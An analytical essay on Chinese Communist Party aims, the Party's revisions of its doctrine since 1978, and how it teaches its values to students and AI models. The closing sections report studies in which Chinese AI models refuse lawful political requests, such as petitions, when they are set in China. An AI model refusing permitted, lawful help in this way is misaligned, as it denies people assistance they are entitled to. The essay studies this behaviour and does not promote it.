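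*Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller set of texts, above all the 2025 white paper on national security. Scobell and He ask what Beijing regards as its core interests, who threatens them and how it responds. They call Beijing's intentions "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused" and argue that fear drives its foreign policy, because its leaders believe the United States wants to break up China and end Party rule. An older count by MacroPolo (2020) also suggests continuity, since People's Daily articles mentioned "core interests" no more prominently under Xi than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao.

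### The case that the Party wants a different world order

Scholars who see larger ambitions mostly give less weight to how often a phrase appears and more to where. For *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* in The Asan Forum, Daniel Tobin read the reports to the 2017 and 2022 Party congresses together with official study guides. Tobin trusts these texts because the Party drafts them over several years and then makes its officials study and apply them. In 2017 Xi announced an era in which China would move closer to "center stage", or "center of the world stage" in the Chinese text. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the Party expects to complete this advance by 2049, and that the phrase is one of the rare statements of what rejuvenation means for other countries.

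Tobin's explanation for the modest language of earlier decades matters most for a world after AGI. In 1956 Mao Zedong wanted China to overtake the United States within about fifty years. His successors spoke far more humbly, but Tobin thinks they were being prudent while China was weak and that the ambition never shrank. Xi became more open about it as China grew stronger.

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used a wider range of evidence in *The Long Game* (2021), comparing Party documents, speeches and memoirs with China's military purchases, economic policies and conduct in international organisations. He found that China's strategy changed when its leaders revised their view of American power. After the Tiananmen crackdown and the fall of the Soviet Union, they quietly tried to weaken American influence over China. After the 2008 financial crisis they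 began building their own influence in Asia, and after 2016 they extended this effort worldwide. Doshi takes the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" as a sign of this last shift, because Party writers use it to refer to a decline in American power. Xi used a version of the phrase in his Shanghai speech on AI.

These scholars do not all predict the same world order. Nadège Rolland studied debates among Chinese officials and academics for *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), and found a wish for partial and loose hegemony over much of the developing world, where governments would owe Beijing deference without being ruled by it. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi combines Marxism with nationalism and believes that history is on China's side. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung reconstructed Xi's ideas from his speeches and writings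 in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024). They interpret the "community with a shared future" as a modern form of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", the imperial idea of a world with China at its centre. On their reading, Xi expects other countries to accept China's pre-eminence but does not insist that they copy its system.

So even most of the scholars with more alarming readings don't conclude that the Party seeks conquest. A world that deferred to Beijing could still contain many kinds of society, as long as none of them challenged the Party.

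### Where they disagree about the same words

The two camps disagree partly about what a word count can show. Party leaders communicate through fixed formulas called *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word to demonstrate loyalty, according to RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*. This gives Kang and colleagues some support, because if the leadership had wanted officials to rally around the rise of the East, the phrase should have appeared in far more than 32 articles. But a congress report binds officials however seldom newspapers repeat it. Tobin cites the mid-century goal of leading the world in strength, and doubts that a country which already ranks itself second would work for decades to stay there. Kang and colleagues could answer that a country can be the strongest without giving orders to others, and that many of the Party's own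 statements promise China won't give them.

Counting also depends on choosing the right search terms. Several scholars raised this problem in letters to the journal, published as *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall pointed out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. The 2025 white paper, for example, blames "some countries" for tariff wars and technology wars, and Scobell and He have no doubt that it chiefly means the United States. A search for "the United States" would miss that passage. If Xi names the country mainly when he is being friendly, the 176 speeches will look more cooperative than his speeches as a whole.

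Kang and colleagues attach importance to Xi's speech at the Party's centenary in 2021. He could have used it to announce larger ambitions, but they write that he mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression. But he also promised in the speech to work for a community with a shared future. Their omission of that promise hardly matters if the phrase is diplomatic politeness, but if Tsang and Cheung are right about what it means, Xi did state an ambition for the world, in words that foreigners tend to skip.

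Jamie Gruffydd-Jones raised a more basic objection in his own letter, that the data show what China says it wants, which may not be what it wants (Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking “What China Wants”*). Kang and colleagues had already argued that Chinese schools teach these statements to young children, so the Party at least wants its own people to believe them. *What Does China Want?*, a defence of their article in the newsletter Pekingnology, adds that such teaching makes the promise politically harder to break later. A reader who commented on the defence was unconvinced, because Britain, imperial Japan and other powers also spoke of protecting trade or resisting empires before they dominated their neighbours.

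A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that limited aims and hegemonic aims are equally likely, and that a China with limited aims would talk peacefully 95 percent of the time. If a China with hegemonic aims would do so 85 percent of the time, peaceful talk should raise the observer's confidence in limited aims only from 50 to 53 percent. If years of teaching the public that China never seeks hegemony would be so awkward for an ambitious government that only 40 percent of such governments would do it, confidence should rise to 70 percent. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether 85 or 40 percent is closer to the truth.

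China's actions are better evidence than its speeches, though they are mixed. The border settlements carry weight because China gave up land to reach them. But Doshi and colleagues note that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks in pursuing them as its capabilities have grown, including in clashes with its neighbours. Minran Liu, in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, complains that people who expect aggression treat almost anything China does, including fearing containment, as proof of it. Liu also doubts that a secret master plan exists, and suggests that Beijing may not yet know what it will want.

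### If no rival could resist

All of this evidence comes from a China that faces a powerful rival. Its list of disputed territories barely changed between 2000 and 2023, while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion to $17 trillion. This suggests that China's claims don't automatically grow with its power. But the United States could have severely punished any expansion throughout those years, so the record can't show what China would claim if no other country could oppose it.

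If Scobell and He are right that fear drives Beijing, its aims might shrink once the United States could no longer threaten it. It would have less reason to build weapons or court allies against Washington. But a frightened government may also want to make sure the danger never returns. After AGI, that could mean inspecting every large computing centre on Earth, or preventing other countries from building advanced AI. A Party with purely defensive aims could end up supervising the whole world, and an American government in the same position would be similarly tempted.

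Tobin's account makes it more likely that the Party's ambitions will grow. If earlier leaders hid their ambitions because China was weak, a decisive lead in AI would remove the reason for hiding them. Chinese security writing already hints at a wider role. In the Center for Strategic Translation's *Preparing China's National Security Strategy for the New Era*, a Chinese strategist named Chen proposes that China "sculpt the international security environment" more actively in the three decades after 2020. Chen was writing about a China with serious competitors, and a far stronger China could do much more to shape that environment. Still, a larger role need not be a harsh one. Chen also wants China to provide more public goods for international security, and abundance would make them easier to provide.

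The promise that China will not seek hegemony may also become easier to break. Pekingnology argues that leaders would suffer politically for contradicting what they have taught the public. Scobell and He likewise think that China's rulers fear the anger of their own people above all. That fear would restrain them less once machines had replaced soldiers and police, though leaders who grew up believing the promise might still want to keep it.

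Non-interference is the hardest commitment to project into the future. China adopted it in the 1950s as one of its Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, when it was poor and had good reason to fear interference from stronger states. A country that could no longer be threatened would not need the rule for protection. It might keep the rule out of conviction, or because policing other societies is troublesome and brings little benefit. The Party already allows itself exceptions. Kang and colleagues, who think China's aims are limited, acknowledge that it often threatens and coerces other countries, usually when it believes they have infringed on its core interests. Since the Party decides what those interests are, it could widen the exceptions without giving up the rule.

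AI could also give Beijing influence that does not look like interference. Schaefer observes that China's free models could make other countries dependent on its technology. If a country used a Chinese system to teach its children, advise its ministers and run its power stations, Beijing could affect decisions there without making threats. Whether Xi kept his promise to protect distinct cultures would then depend on how Chinese engineers had designed the system, and on whether the country could inspect it or switch to another.

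If the Party did keep its word completely, other societies could go on arguing about their values and changing them, even if China did not. But people living under dictators might not have that freedom. Belarus and Cuba are founding members of WAICO, and if China supplied their governments with powerful AI and asked no questions about its use, it could help those governments stay in power permanently.

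## How far the Party has revised its own doctrine

When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, the Party taught that class struggle was its main task, that markets bred capitalism and that Confucius had been a reactionary. Today it runs a market economy, recruits business owners as members and claims Confucius as part of its heritage. A doctrine can change because people examined it and found it inadequate, or because its leaders needed it to serve another purpose. Only the first would count as reflection about values, so it matters who could propose each change and which beliefs nobody could question.

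### 1978: practice as the test of truth

Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, rested his authority on the "two whatevers", a promise that the Party would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. On 11 May 1978 the newspaper Guangming Daily printed an indirect reply, "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher in Nanjing, had written the first version, and Hu Yaobang, who was running the Central Party School, had his staff rework it. They argued, as orthodox Marxists, that people find out whether any theory is true, including Mao's, by acting on it and seeing what happens.

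The Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, had made the question urgent. Many senior officials, including Deng Xiaoping, had suffered in it, and they could not reverse Mao's policies while the whatevers remained in force. Deng backed the article, and so did a growing number of generals and provincial leaders. In December 1978 the Central Committee dropped class struggle as the Party's main task and turned to economic development. In its 2021 resolution on history, the Committee still approves of the debate and quotes Deng's warning that no party can progress "when thinking turns rigid and blind faith is the fashion".

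The nearest thing the Party has to a general licence for revision is "seek truth from facts", an old phrase that Mao made a Party motto and Deng later turned against Mao's heirs. It is more useful for revising the Party's methods than its goals. A few harvests can show that family farms grow more grain than communes, but not how much extra grain would justify a loss of equality. The Party still judges its work by three measures that Deng set out in 1992: productive forces, national strength and living standards. An official can cite them against almost any policy, but can't use them to decide whether they are the right measures.

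### 1979: four principles outside the debate

Early in 1979 the Party gathered its theorists to discuss what else should change. Elsewhere in Beijing, people were putting up posters on Democracy Wall, some of which demanded political freedom. On 30 March, in *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, Deng (1979) told the theorists that modernization required China to keep to the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

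Deng argued that only socialism had saved China, that imperialism and feudalism explained why the country was still poorer than the capitalist countries, and that a socialist economy produced for people's needs. But he did not treat socialism's superiority as an open question. When some people said that socialism was inferior to capitalism, he responded, "We must demolish this contention." He also condemned the ultra-left followers of the late Mao, though he said he wanted to emphasize the doubters on the right.

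According to the 8964 Museum, a website that draws here on the historian Yang Jisheng, these were "the four issues on which debate would not be allowed". The conference ended abruptly a few days later, less than eleven months after the article on testing truth, and the authorities banned the democracy walls by force.

### 1981: Mao's errors and Mao Zedong Thought

The Party still had to explain how its founder, Mao, had led it into disaster. Deng and Hu Yaobang presided over the drafting of a resolution on history, and the Party theorist Hu Qiaomu led the writing group, according to the editors' note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981). The drafting took more than a year. About 4,000 senior officials discussed a draft in the autumn of 1980, and some wanted a much harsher verdict on Mao. Deng refused because he thought discrediting Mao would discredit the Party and the state.

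The CCP Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981) held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution but judged his merits to be primary and his errors secondary. At the same session, the Committee replaced Hua Guofeng with Hu Yaobang as Party chairman. Suettinger's *Negotiating History* (2017) treats the resolution as a leading example of how Chinese leaders have manipulated history to strengthen their own position. The resolution did strengthen Deng's position, but it also helped settle the cases of very many people whom the Party had wrongly persecuted, and few ruling parties have written so critically about their own founder.

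The drafters preserved Mao's doctrine by separating it from Mao himself. The Party defines Mao Zedong Thought as principles and experience "proven correct through practice", a definition the Central Committee repeated in 2021. Mao's mistakes are therefore not part of Mao Zedong Thought, even those he taught repeatedly. This definition lets the Party drop almost anything without saying that its doctrine was wrong. The Party also need not ask whether the doctrine, or one-party rule, had made the disaster possible.

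Deng came close to asking that in August 1980. He blamed the disaster partly on institutions that concentrated power and let leaders stay in office for life. His remedies included retirement for old officials and more collective leadership, all within one-party rule. He also wanted to promote many younger officials, provided they were people "who adhere to the Four Cardinal Principles and have professional knowledge".

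The 1981 resolution was meant to end the argument over the Party's past mistakes. China Daily (2026) reprints Deng's view that studying past mistakes "enables us to unify the thinking of the whole Party". In 2021, the Central Committee declared that the basic conclusions of the 1945 and 1981 resolutions were still valid.

### 1987 and 1992: room for markets

By the mid-1980s China had private traders, foreign investors and widening differences in pay, all of which Marxists associated with capitalism. At the 1987 congress Zhao Ziyang, then general secretary, justified these by saying that China was already socialist but only in the primary stage of socialism, which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. He argued that a country that had skipped capitalism still had to build the productive forces that other countries had built under it, and could use markets and private business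 to do so. The congress adopted this theory with Deng's support. It also restated the limits on politics by putting the Four Cardinal Principles into the Party's "basic line".

Deng had drawn the same distinction the previous winter. *Deng Xiaoping Selected Works* (2020) includes a talk of 6 February 1987 under the title "Planning and the market are both means of developing the productive forces". Less than six weeks earlier, he had given one called "Take a clear-cut stand against bourgeois liberalization". "Bourgeois liberalization" was the Party's term for demands for Western political freedoms. Hu Yaobang lost his post between the two talks, after student demonstrations, for being too tolerant of such demands.

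In June 1989 the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Zhao, who had opposed martial law, spent the rest of his life under house arrest, while conservatives argued that market reform had encouraged the unrest. Then the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 1992 Deng, who was 87 and held no office, toured southern China and insisted that neither planning nor markets defined socialism. That October the Party congress formally adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy," but Deng had set the direction. The Party still required public ownership to remain the mainstay of the economy and did not open its own rule to discussion.

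### 2001 and 2002: business owners join the Party

After Tiananmen, the Party stopped recruiting private business owners, although many existing members went on to start companies. By 2001 the private sector had grown too large for the Party to keep excluding its owners. In a speech on 1 July that year, General Secretary Jiang Zemin proposed admitting them. He justified this with his theory of the Three Represents, under which the Party represents advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the basic interests of the overwhelming majority. The 2002 congress added the theory to the Party constitution and opened membership to "advanced elements" of other social strata. The constitution now described the Party as the vanguard of the whole nation as well as of the working class.

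When Jiang widened the Party's idea of whom it was for, some older Marxists defended the original idea, protesting that a workers' party could not admit employers. Under Jiang, the authorities silenced them by closing two left-wing magazines that had published the criticism, *Pursuit of Truth* and *Midstream*.

His motives are hard to separate. Owners of growing companies were the group most likely to become a rival source of power, so admitting them protected the Party. The decision may also have reflected a real change of belief about who contributes to society.

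### 2017: a new principal contradiction

The principal contradiction defines the Party's main task, so changing it is one of the largest revisions the Party can make. The Party has changed it several times.

| Period | The contradiction | The task it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1949 | Imperialism against the nation; feudalism against the people | Revolution |
| 1956 | People's demand for rapid economic and cultural development against what the country could provide | Industrialization |
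| From 1957, under Mao | Workers against the bourgeoisie | Class struggle |
| After 1978 | Growing material and cultural needs against backward production | Economic growth |
| Since 2017 | Growing needs for a better life against unbalanced and inadequate development | Better and more evenly shared development |

A Party congress adopted the 1956 version, but that formal approval did little to stop Mao from overturning it within about a year. In 2021 the Central Committee called it regrettable that the Party had not fully upheld the 1956 line.

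The 2017 change differs from the others because success prompted it. In the Chinese Communist Party's *Resolution on Amending the CCP Constitution* (2017), the congress endorsed Xi's conclusion that the contradiction had "evolved" with Chinese society. People who had enough to eat wanted more than goods, and Xi's report listed democracy, the rule of law, fairness, security and a better environment among their demands. This is some evidence that a secure Party can still revise its doctrine. But there was no open debate like the one in 1978, and the same congress wrote into the constitution that Party leadership is the "most essential attribute" of Chinese socialism.

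### Subjects closed since 2013

Under Xi the Party has added to the list of things its members may not question. In April 2013 the Central Committee's General Office sent officials Document No. 9, which warned them against seven lines of thought: Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, neoliberal economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism", and doubts about the reforms or about whether China was really socialist. The last item was aimed partly at critics on the left. The Party was now protecting Deng's reforms, which had begun as a challenge to orthodoxy. The document was secret, and in 2015 a Beijing court jailed the journalist Gao Yu for leaking it.

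"Historical nihilism" is the Party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own. In a January 2013 speech to the new Central Committee, Xi said that the Soviet Union fell partly because people there had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet party's whole history. He told members not to use the Mao period to reject the reform period, or vice versa. In 2016 the authorities took control of *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a history magazine run by liberal Party veterans that had examined the disasters of the Mao years. A 2018 law protects the reputations of "heroes and martyrs", and since March 2021 people who insult or slander them have risked up to three years in prison. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison after he suggested that more Chinese soldiers had died in a border clash with India than officials admitted.

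These rules make it harder to re-examine the Party's values, because people learn what is wrong with a doctrine partly from its results. In 1980 thousands of officials argued about Mao's record as part of a Party inquiry, but a private historian who attempted a similar inquiry today would risk punishment. In its 2021 resolution, the CCP Central Committee asks members for a "correct" outlook on Party history, which the English version translates as "rational".

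The Party has also made Xi's leadership a fixed part of its doctrine. In 1979 Deng insisted that leaders were "human beings, not demigods", and the Party constitution still forbids personality cults. Yet in 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 an amendment to the Party constitution, published by Xinhua, required members to uphold Xi's core position. The Party had limited its leaders' power because of what Mao did, and under Xi it has undone many of those limits. Revising its doctrine has therefore not always made the Party more open.

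### "Self-revolution" and the "second combination"

Xi's own term for change is "self-revolution", which the Party's translators usually render as "self-reform". In 1945 a visitor to the Communist base at Yan'an asked Mao how the Party would escape the cycle in which Chinese dynasties rose, decayed and fell. Mao answered that the people would supervise the government. Xi says the Party has since found a second answer in self-revolution.

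In a speech to the Central Committee in October 2026, which the CPC Central Committee published on 1 November, Xi said that the Party's self-revolution has a "strict definition". It means turning the blade inward, governing the Party strictly and keeping it advanced and pure, so that it never changes its nature and each generation inherits the red state. This allows the Party to admit faults and punish officials, including very senior ones. It does not invite members to reconsider what the Party is for, because the stated aim of self-revolution is to preserve that purpose.

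The "second combination" has more potential to change the doctrine. The first combination fits Marxism to China's conditions, and the second joins Marxism with China's "fine traditional culture", although the Party ran a national campaign against Confucius as late as 1974. (Mao called for a "second" integration in the 1950s, but he meant another attempt at the first kind.) In June 2023 Xi called the second combination "another emancipation of the mind", ranking it with the one that began Deng Xiaoping's reforms in 1978.

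Chinese tradition contains ideas that could support serious criticism. In the fourth century BC, the Confucian philosopher Mencius ranked the people above the ruler and held that a tyrant forfeits the right to rule. Confucian officials had a duty to tell emperors they were wrong. A reformer could now cite these ideas as part of official doctrine. But the Party decides which parts of the tradition are "fine". In its October 2026 resolution, the CPC Central Committee tells officials to draw on traditional ideas of loyalty and good faith, integrity, shame, caution and self-examination. The passage lists qualities a ruler would want in subordinates but omits the duty to correct a ruler.

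### The October 2026 resolution

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and adopted a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", or discipline inside the Party. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) credits the Party's success to the ideal of communism, the greatness of the nation and the courage to "correct errors", and describes popular oversight and self-reform as the Party's own discoveries. Only 162 full members attended, although the 2022 congress had elected 205. The communique does not explain the gap, but the session also handled disciplinary cases and filled vacant seats.

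Xi led the drafting group, with three other members of the Standing Committee as deputies. One of them was Wang Huning, a former professor of politics who helped to shape the doctrines of Xi and his two predecessors. The leadership asked regions and departments for their views in January, commissioned 16 institutions to study 23 topics, and circulated a draft inside the Party in August. It also consulted retired officials and China's small non-Communist parties. Cowhig (2026), in *Sec Xi Explains Drafting Process for 5th Plenum Decision on Party Self-Governance*, writes that he had not seen so much detail about drafting before. Xi says the drafters used as many suggestions as they could. But *Press conference on guiding principles from fifth plenary session* (2026) records that the official who presented the resolution to journalists said Xi had played a "decisive role". In 1981, by contrast,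 Deng shared supervision of the drafting with Hu Yaobang.

The resolution adds another body of doctrine under Xi's name, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building". It calls for the Party to assess officials' "Party spirit", including their loyalty, when considering them for promotion. Xi told the meeting that a growing share of members were born after the reforms began and that this created new demands for their education. The leadership evidently doesn't assume that the next generation will adopt its values without being taught them.

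The CPC Central Committee tells members to seek truth from facts, expose faults and not keep quiet for the sake of harmony. In the same passage, it tells them to bring their thinking into line with the central leadership's analysis of the situation. They must fight all words and deeds that contradict the Party's theory or policies, and "improper discussion" of the central leadership remains forbidden. A member can use the facts to challenge a local official who has faked a growth figure, but if the facts suggest that the leadership has misjudged the country, the member is supposed to accept the leadership's account of them.

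### How the constitution changes, and why 2027 matters

The Party's constitution is formally easy to amend. The Central Committee proposes a text, which takes effect as soon as a congress of roughly 2,300 delegates adopts it. Every congress since 1982 has amended the constitution, and those of 2017 and 2022 did so unanimously. Any clause can be amended, including the one on Party leadership.

The main obstacle is getting a proposal onto the agenda, which the Politburo controls. In 2026, it chose the plenum's subject at a meeting in July and approved the draft for submission at another in September (*20th CPC Central Committee starts fifth plenary session* (2026)). Anyone who wanted to limit the Party's power by amendment would first have to persuade its members, whose duty is to defend that power.

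The next congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Xi will be 74 and is "almost certain" to win a fourth term, according to CNA's *China's Communist Party elite hold key talks on governance* (2026). AI is advancing quickly, so the doctrine and leaders this congress chooses could be in place when the Party has to decide what to do with much more capable systems. The delegates might also raise the status of Xi's ideas further or indicate who will succeed him. If they required loyalty to the office of general secretary instead of to Xi by name, a successor could more easily revise what Xi has said.

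### Have the ends changed, or only the means?

On one reading, the Party freely revises its means but never its monopoly on power. None of the changes since 1978 allowed another party to compete for office. The four principles fit this pattern. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Four Basic Principles*, the "dictatorship of the proletariat" became the "people's democratic dictatorship" in 1982. The "socialist road" meant public ownership and self-reliance to Deng in 1979, but later came to allow stock markets and billionaires. The Party has added each new leader's theories to the fourth principle. Only the principle of Party leadership has kept its central meaning, although its reach has varied. In 1987 Zhao won approval for a plan to separate the Party from day-to-day government, but the leadership abandoned it after 1989, and Xi has brought the two closer together.

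On the other reading, the Party's goals have changed a great deal since 1976. Mao's last campaigns put equality and class struggle ahead of economic output. Today's leaders want a rich and powerful nation, honour its ancient culture and count entrepreneurs among its builders. Some foreign Maoists saw the change early. In a critique of the 1981 resolution hosted by the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line, one group argued that the resolution differed from Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin more in style than in substance. Party theorists reply that communism has remained the final aim. But if that aim is centuries away, the goals that guide policy in the meantime can change completely while the aim stays in the constitution.

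Both readings could be right, because a party might change nearly all its goals except staying in power. But they conflict over why the other goals changed. If the leadership values keeping power most, it should change its other goals only when doing so helps the Party stay in power. If leaders also change goals because they come to see them as mistaken, some changes should weaken the Party's hold on power. We can't tell from the record since 1978 which is right, since every major revision plausibly helped the Party survive. The limits on leaders' tenure in the 1980s come closest to giving up power, but they restrained individuals more than the Party, and Xi has reversed the most important of them.

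Archived minutes of the Politburo's discussions in 1978, 1992 and 2001 would show whether leaders argued about what was right or about what would keep them in office, though they may have used one kind of argument while acting on the other motive. Leaders' private papers may also contain views they could not express in office. In secret recordings made under house arrest, Zhao Ziyang concluded that parliamentary democracy was the best system available. If other leaders privately reached similar conclusions, the Party's insistence on its monopoly on power would owe less to shared conviction and more to rules that prevent anyone in office from saying so.

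Future behaviour would be stronger evidence. It would strongly support the second reading if a secure leadership gave up real control, for example by letting courts overrule the Party or letting independent historians reassess the 1981 verdict, or if a member publicly argued for changing one of the four principles and kept his post. It would support the first reading if the Party became much more secure and still closed more subjects to debate.

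The Party came closest to examining its basic aims and hearing objections in the debates of 1978 to 1980. The leadership was divided, and Deng's side needed an argument that could defeat Mao's authority. Since then, leaders have mostly settled each revision among themselves and then taught it to everyone else. Xi has removed most of his rivals, so a split like the one that opened the debate in 1978 is less likely while he remains in charge, though his succession could produce one.

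## How the Party passes its values on to students and AI models

After the leadership revises its doctrine, it has to teach the new version to the rest of the country, and now also to the AI systems that people consult. If this teaching worked perfectly, nobody outside the leadership would press it to re-examine official values. Researchers have measured how well the teaching works on university students and, since 2023, on AI models.

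### New politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools. The Ministry of Education wanted schooling to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The new books used the word "election" 120 times, up from twice in the old ones, but they also taught that political participation is orderly only under the Party's leadership. They praised state-owned companies and warned that markets left alone widen income gaps.

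Provinces switched in different years, and each gave the new books only to students starting senior high school. Students one year ahead kept the old books until they graduated. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment, a situation that resembles an experiment although no researcher arranged it. They could not just compare all old-book students with all new-book students, because the new-book students were younger and because richer provinces tended to switch earlier.

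They compared changes instead. Suppose that average trust in officials, on a scale of 1 to 5, rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between one year-group and the next in a province that switched books between them, and from 3.0 to 3.1 between the same year-groups in a province that did not. The estimated effect of the books is the difference between the two rises, 0.2. The estimate is right only if nothing else affected one year-group but not the next in just the provinces that were switching books at the time.

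In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common and less useful. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of free markets and unconstrained democracy. Most of these shifts were modest, at between 10 and 20 percent of a standard deviation. In the raw answers, the share of students who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the textbooks had not made students more trusting in general.

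On the median question, 8 percent of the people who would not otherwise have held the intended view came to hold it. This share, called the persuasion rate, is at the top of the 3 to 8 percent range that earlier research found for the American television channel Fox News.

The government did not get everything it wanted. The new books had no reliable effect on national identity or on attitudes to ethnic minorities. Students' views on the environment moved slightly away from the government's aims, though the change could have been due to chance. Students who had used the new books were no more active in politics, but they were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds.

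Only 18.6 percent of Peking University's undergraduates answered the survey, so the team later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored it. The effects in the two groups had the same direction on 8 of 12 measures, but differed considerably on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders. Peking University students are also unusually good at learning textbooks, which would make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for liberal views, which would make the effects smaller.

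Two other limits matter more for the question of lock-in. The survey left out taboo subjects such as multi-party elections and opinions of the Party itself, so its results don't show whether the students accepted the Party's right to rule. And because both groups had spent their whole school lives under Party curricula, the experiment measured the effect of revising the curriculum. A lifetime of official teaching may have a much larger effect. Some of the measured effect may also have come from factual information. Students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds village elections, and knowing this could reasonably lead them to rate the country as more democratic.

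### What Party members believe

Party members have a duty to study the official values, so they should be the most likely people in China to have absorbed them. *Enlightened One-Party Rule?* (Ji and Jiang, 2020) compared members with ordinary citizens in several national surveys from the preceding decade. On average, members held more progressive views on gender equality, openness to international exchange and political pluralism.

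The result on pluralism is surprising because the Party's doctrine excludes any competition for power. It is possibly because the Party recruits many educated people, who may have held these views before they joined. Members can also favour pluralism more than the public does and still support one-party rule. But the surveys suggest that decades of political study have not given members uniform beliefs. In October 2026, the leadership decided to assess officials' "Party spirit" before promoting them. This could change members' views or just make them more careful when answering surveys.

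Opinion among the wider public also varies. SCCEI's *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary of survey research from a Stanford University centre, describes opinions that cluster loosely around markets, democracy and nationalism. These clusters do not divide people into supporters and opponents of the regime. A process of reflection would therefore have plenty of disagreement to draw on, if the Party ever allowed one.

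### Twelve values and an exam for AI

Since its 2012 congress, the Party has promoted twelve "core socialist values" that summarise what it wants people to believe. Four are for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are for individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). Few people anywhere would reject the list, but the Party decides what each word means, as it does with the adjectives that describe China in 2049.

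Since August 2023, the government's Interim Measures on generative AI have required AI services to uphold the core socialist values too. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 sets this requirement and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines unity and stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recorded 238 such registrations in 2024. As with social media, the government leaves the censoring to companies and punishes those that do it badly.

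A company also needs to know what counts as upholding the values. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, turns the question into something like an exam:

- The company samples each source of training text before using it. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful, it may not use the source.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. These fall into five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
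- It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

Much of this would be unremarkable in any country. The last requirement reveals the most about how the Party passes on its values, because a company cannot meet it by making its model refuse to talk about China. The model has to answer, and its answers have to satisfy a regulator whose political superiors punish "historical nihilism".

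The leadership takes a direct interest in what people read online. In the month the standard took effect, Xi led a Politburo study session on governing the online environment. Regulators also enforce the rules on AI after its release. Pan and Xu report that during a campaign between April and July 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content.

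### What Chinese models refuse to do

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for each model where they could. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so lower capability or general caution cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one that predated the 2023 rules. The rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM came out of a university, which might also explain its lower rate.

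A September 2026 experiment shows more precisely what the models refuse to help with. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town.

| Developer's country | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
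|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from Moonshot, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues made the same request about Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels.

The requests also varied in whether they involved organising other people and whether they supported the government. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, but 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government. Political scientists had earlier found the same priority among censors of Chinese social media, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead people to organise.

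This pattern is some evidence that the Party's censorship is a means of protecting the Chinese government from its own population, rather than an end in itself. A model trained to protect public order for its own sake would probably respond as cautiously to a petition in Canada as to one in Shanghai. But the companies built these restrictions, not the Party's leaders, and the restrictions may reflect only what the companies expect regulators to punish.

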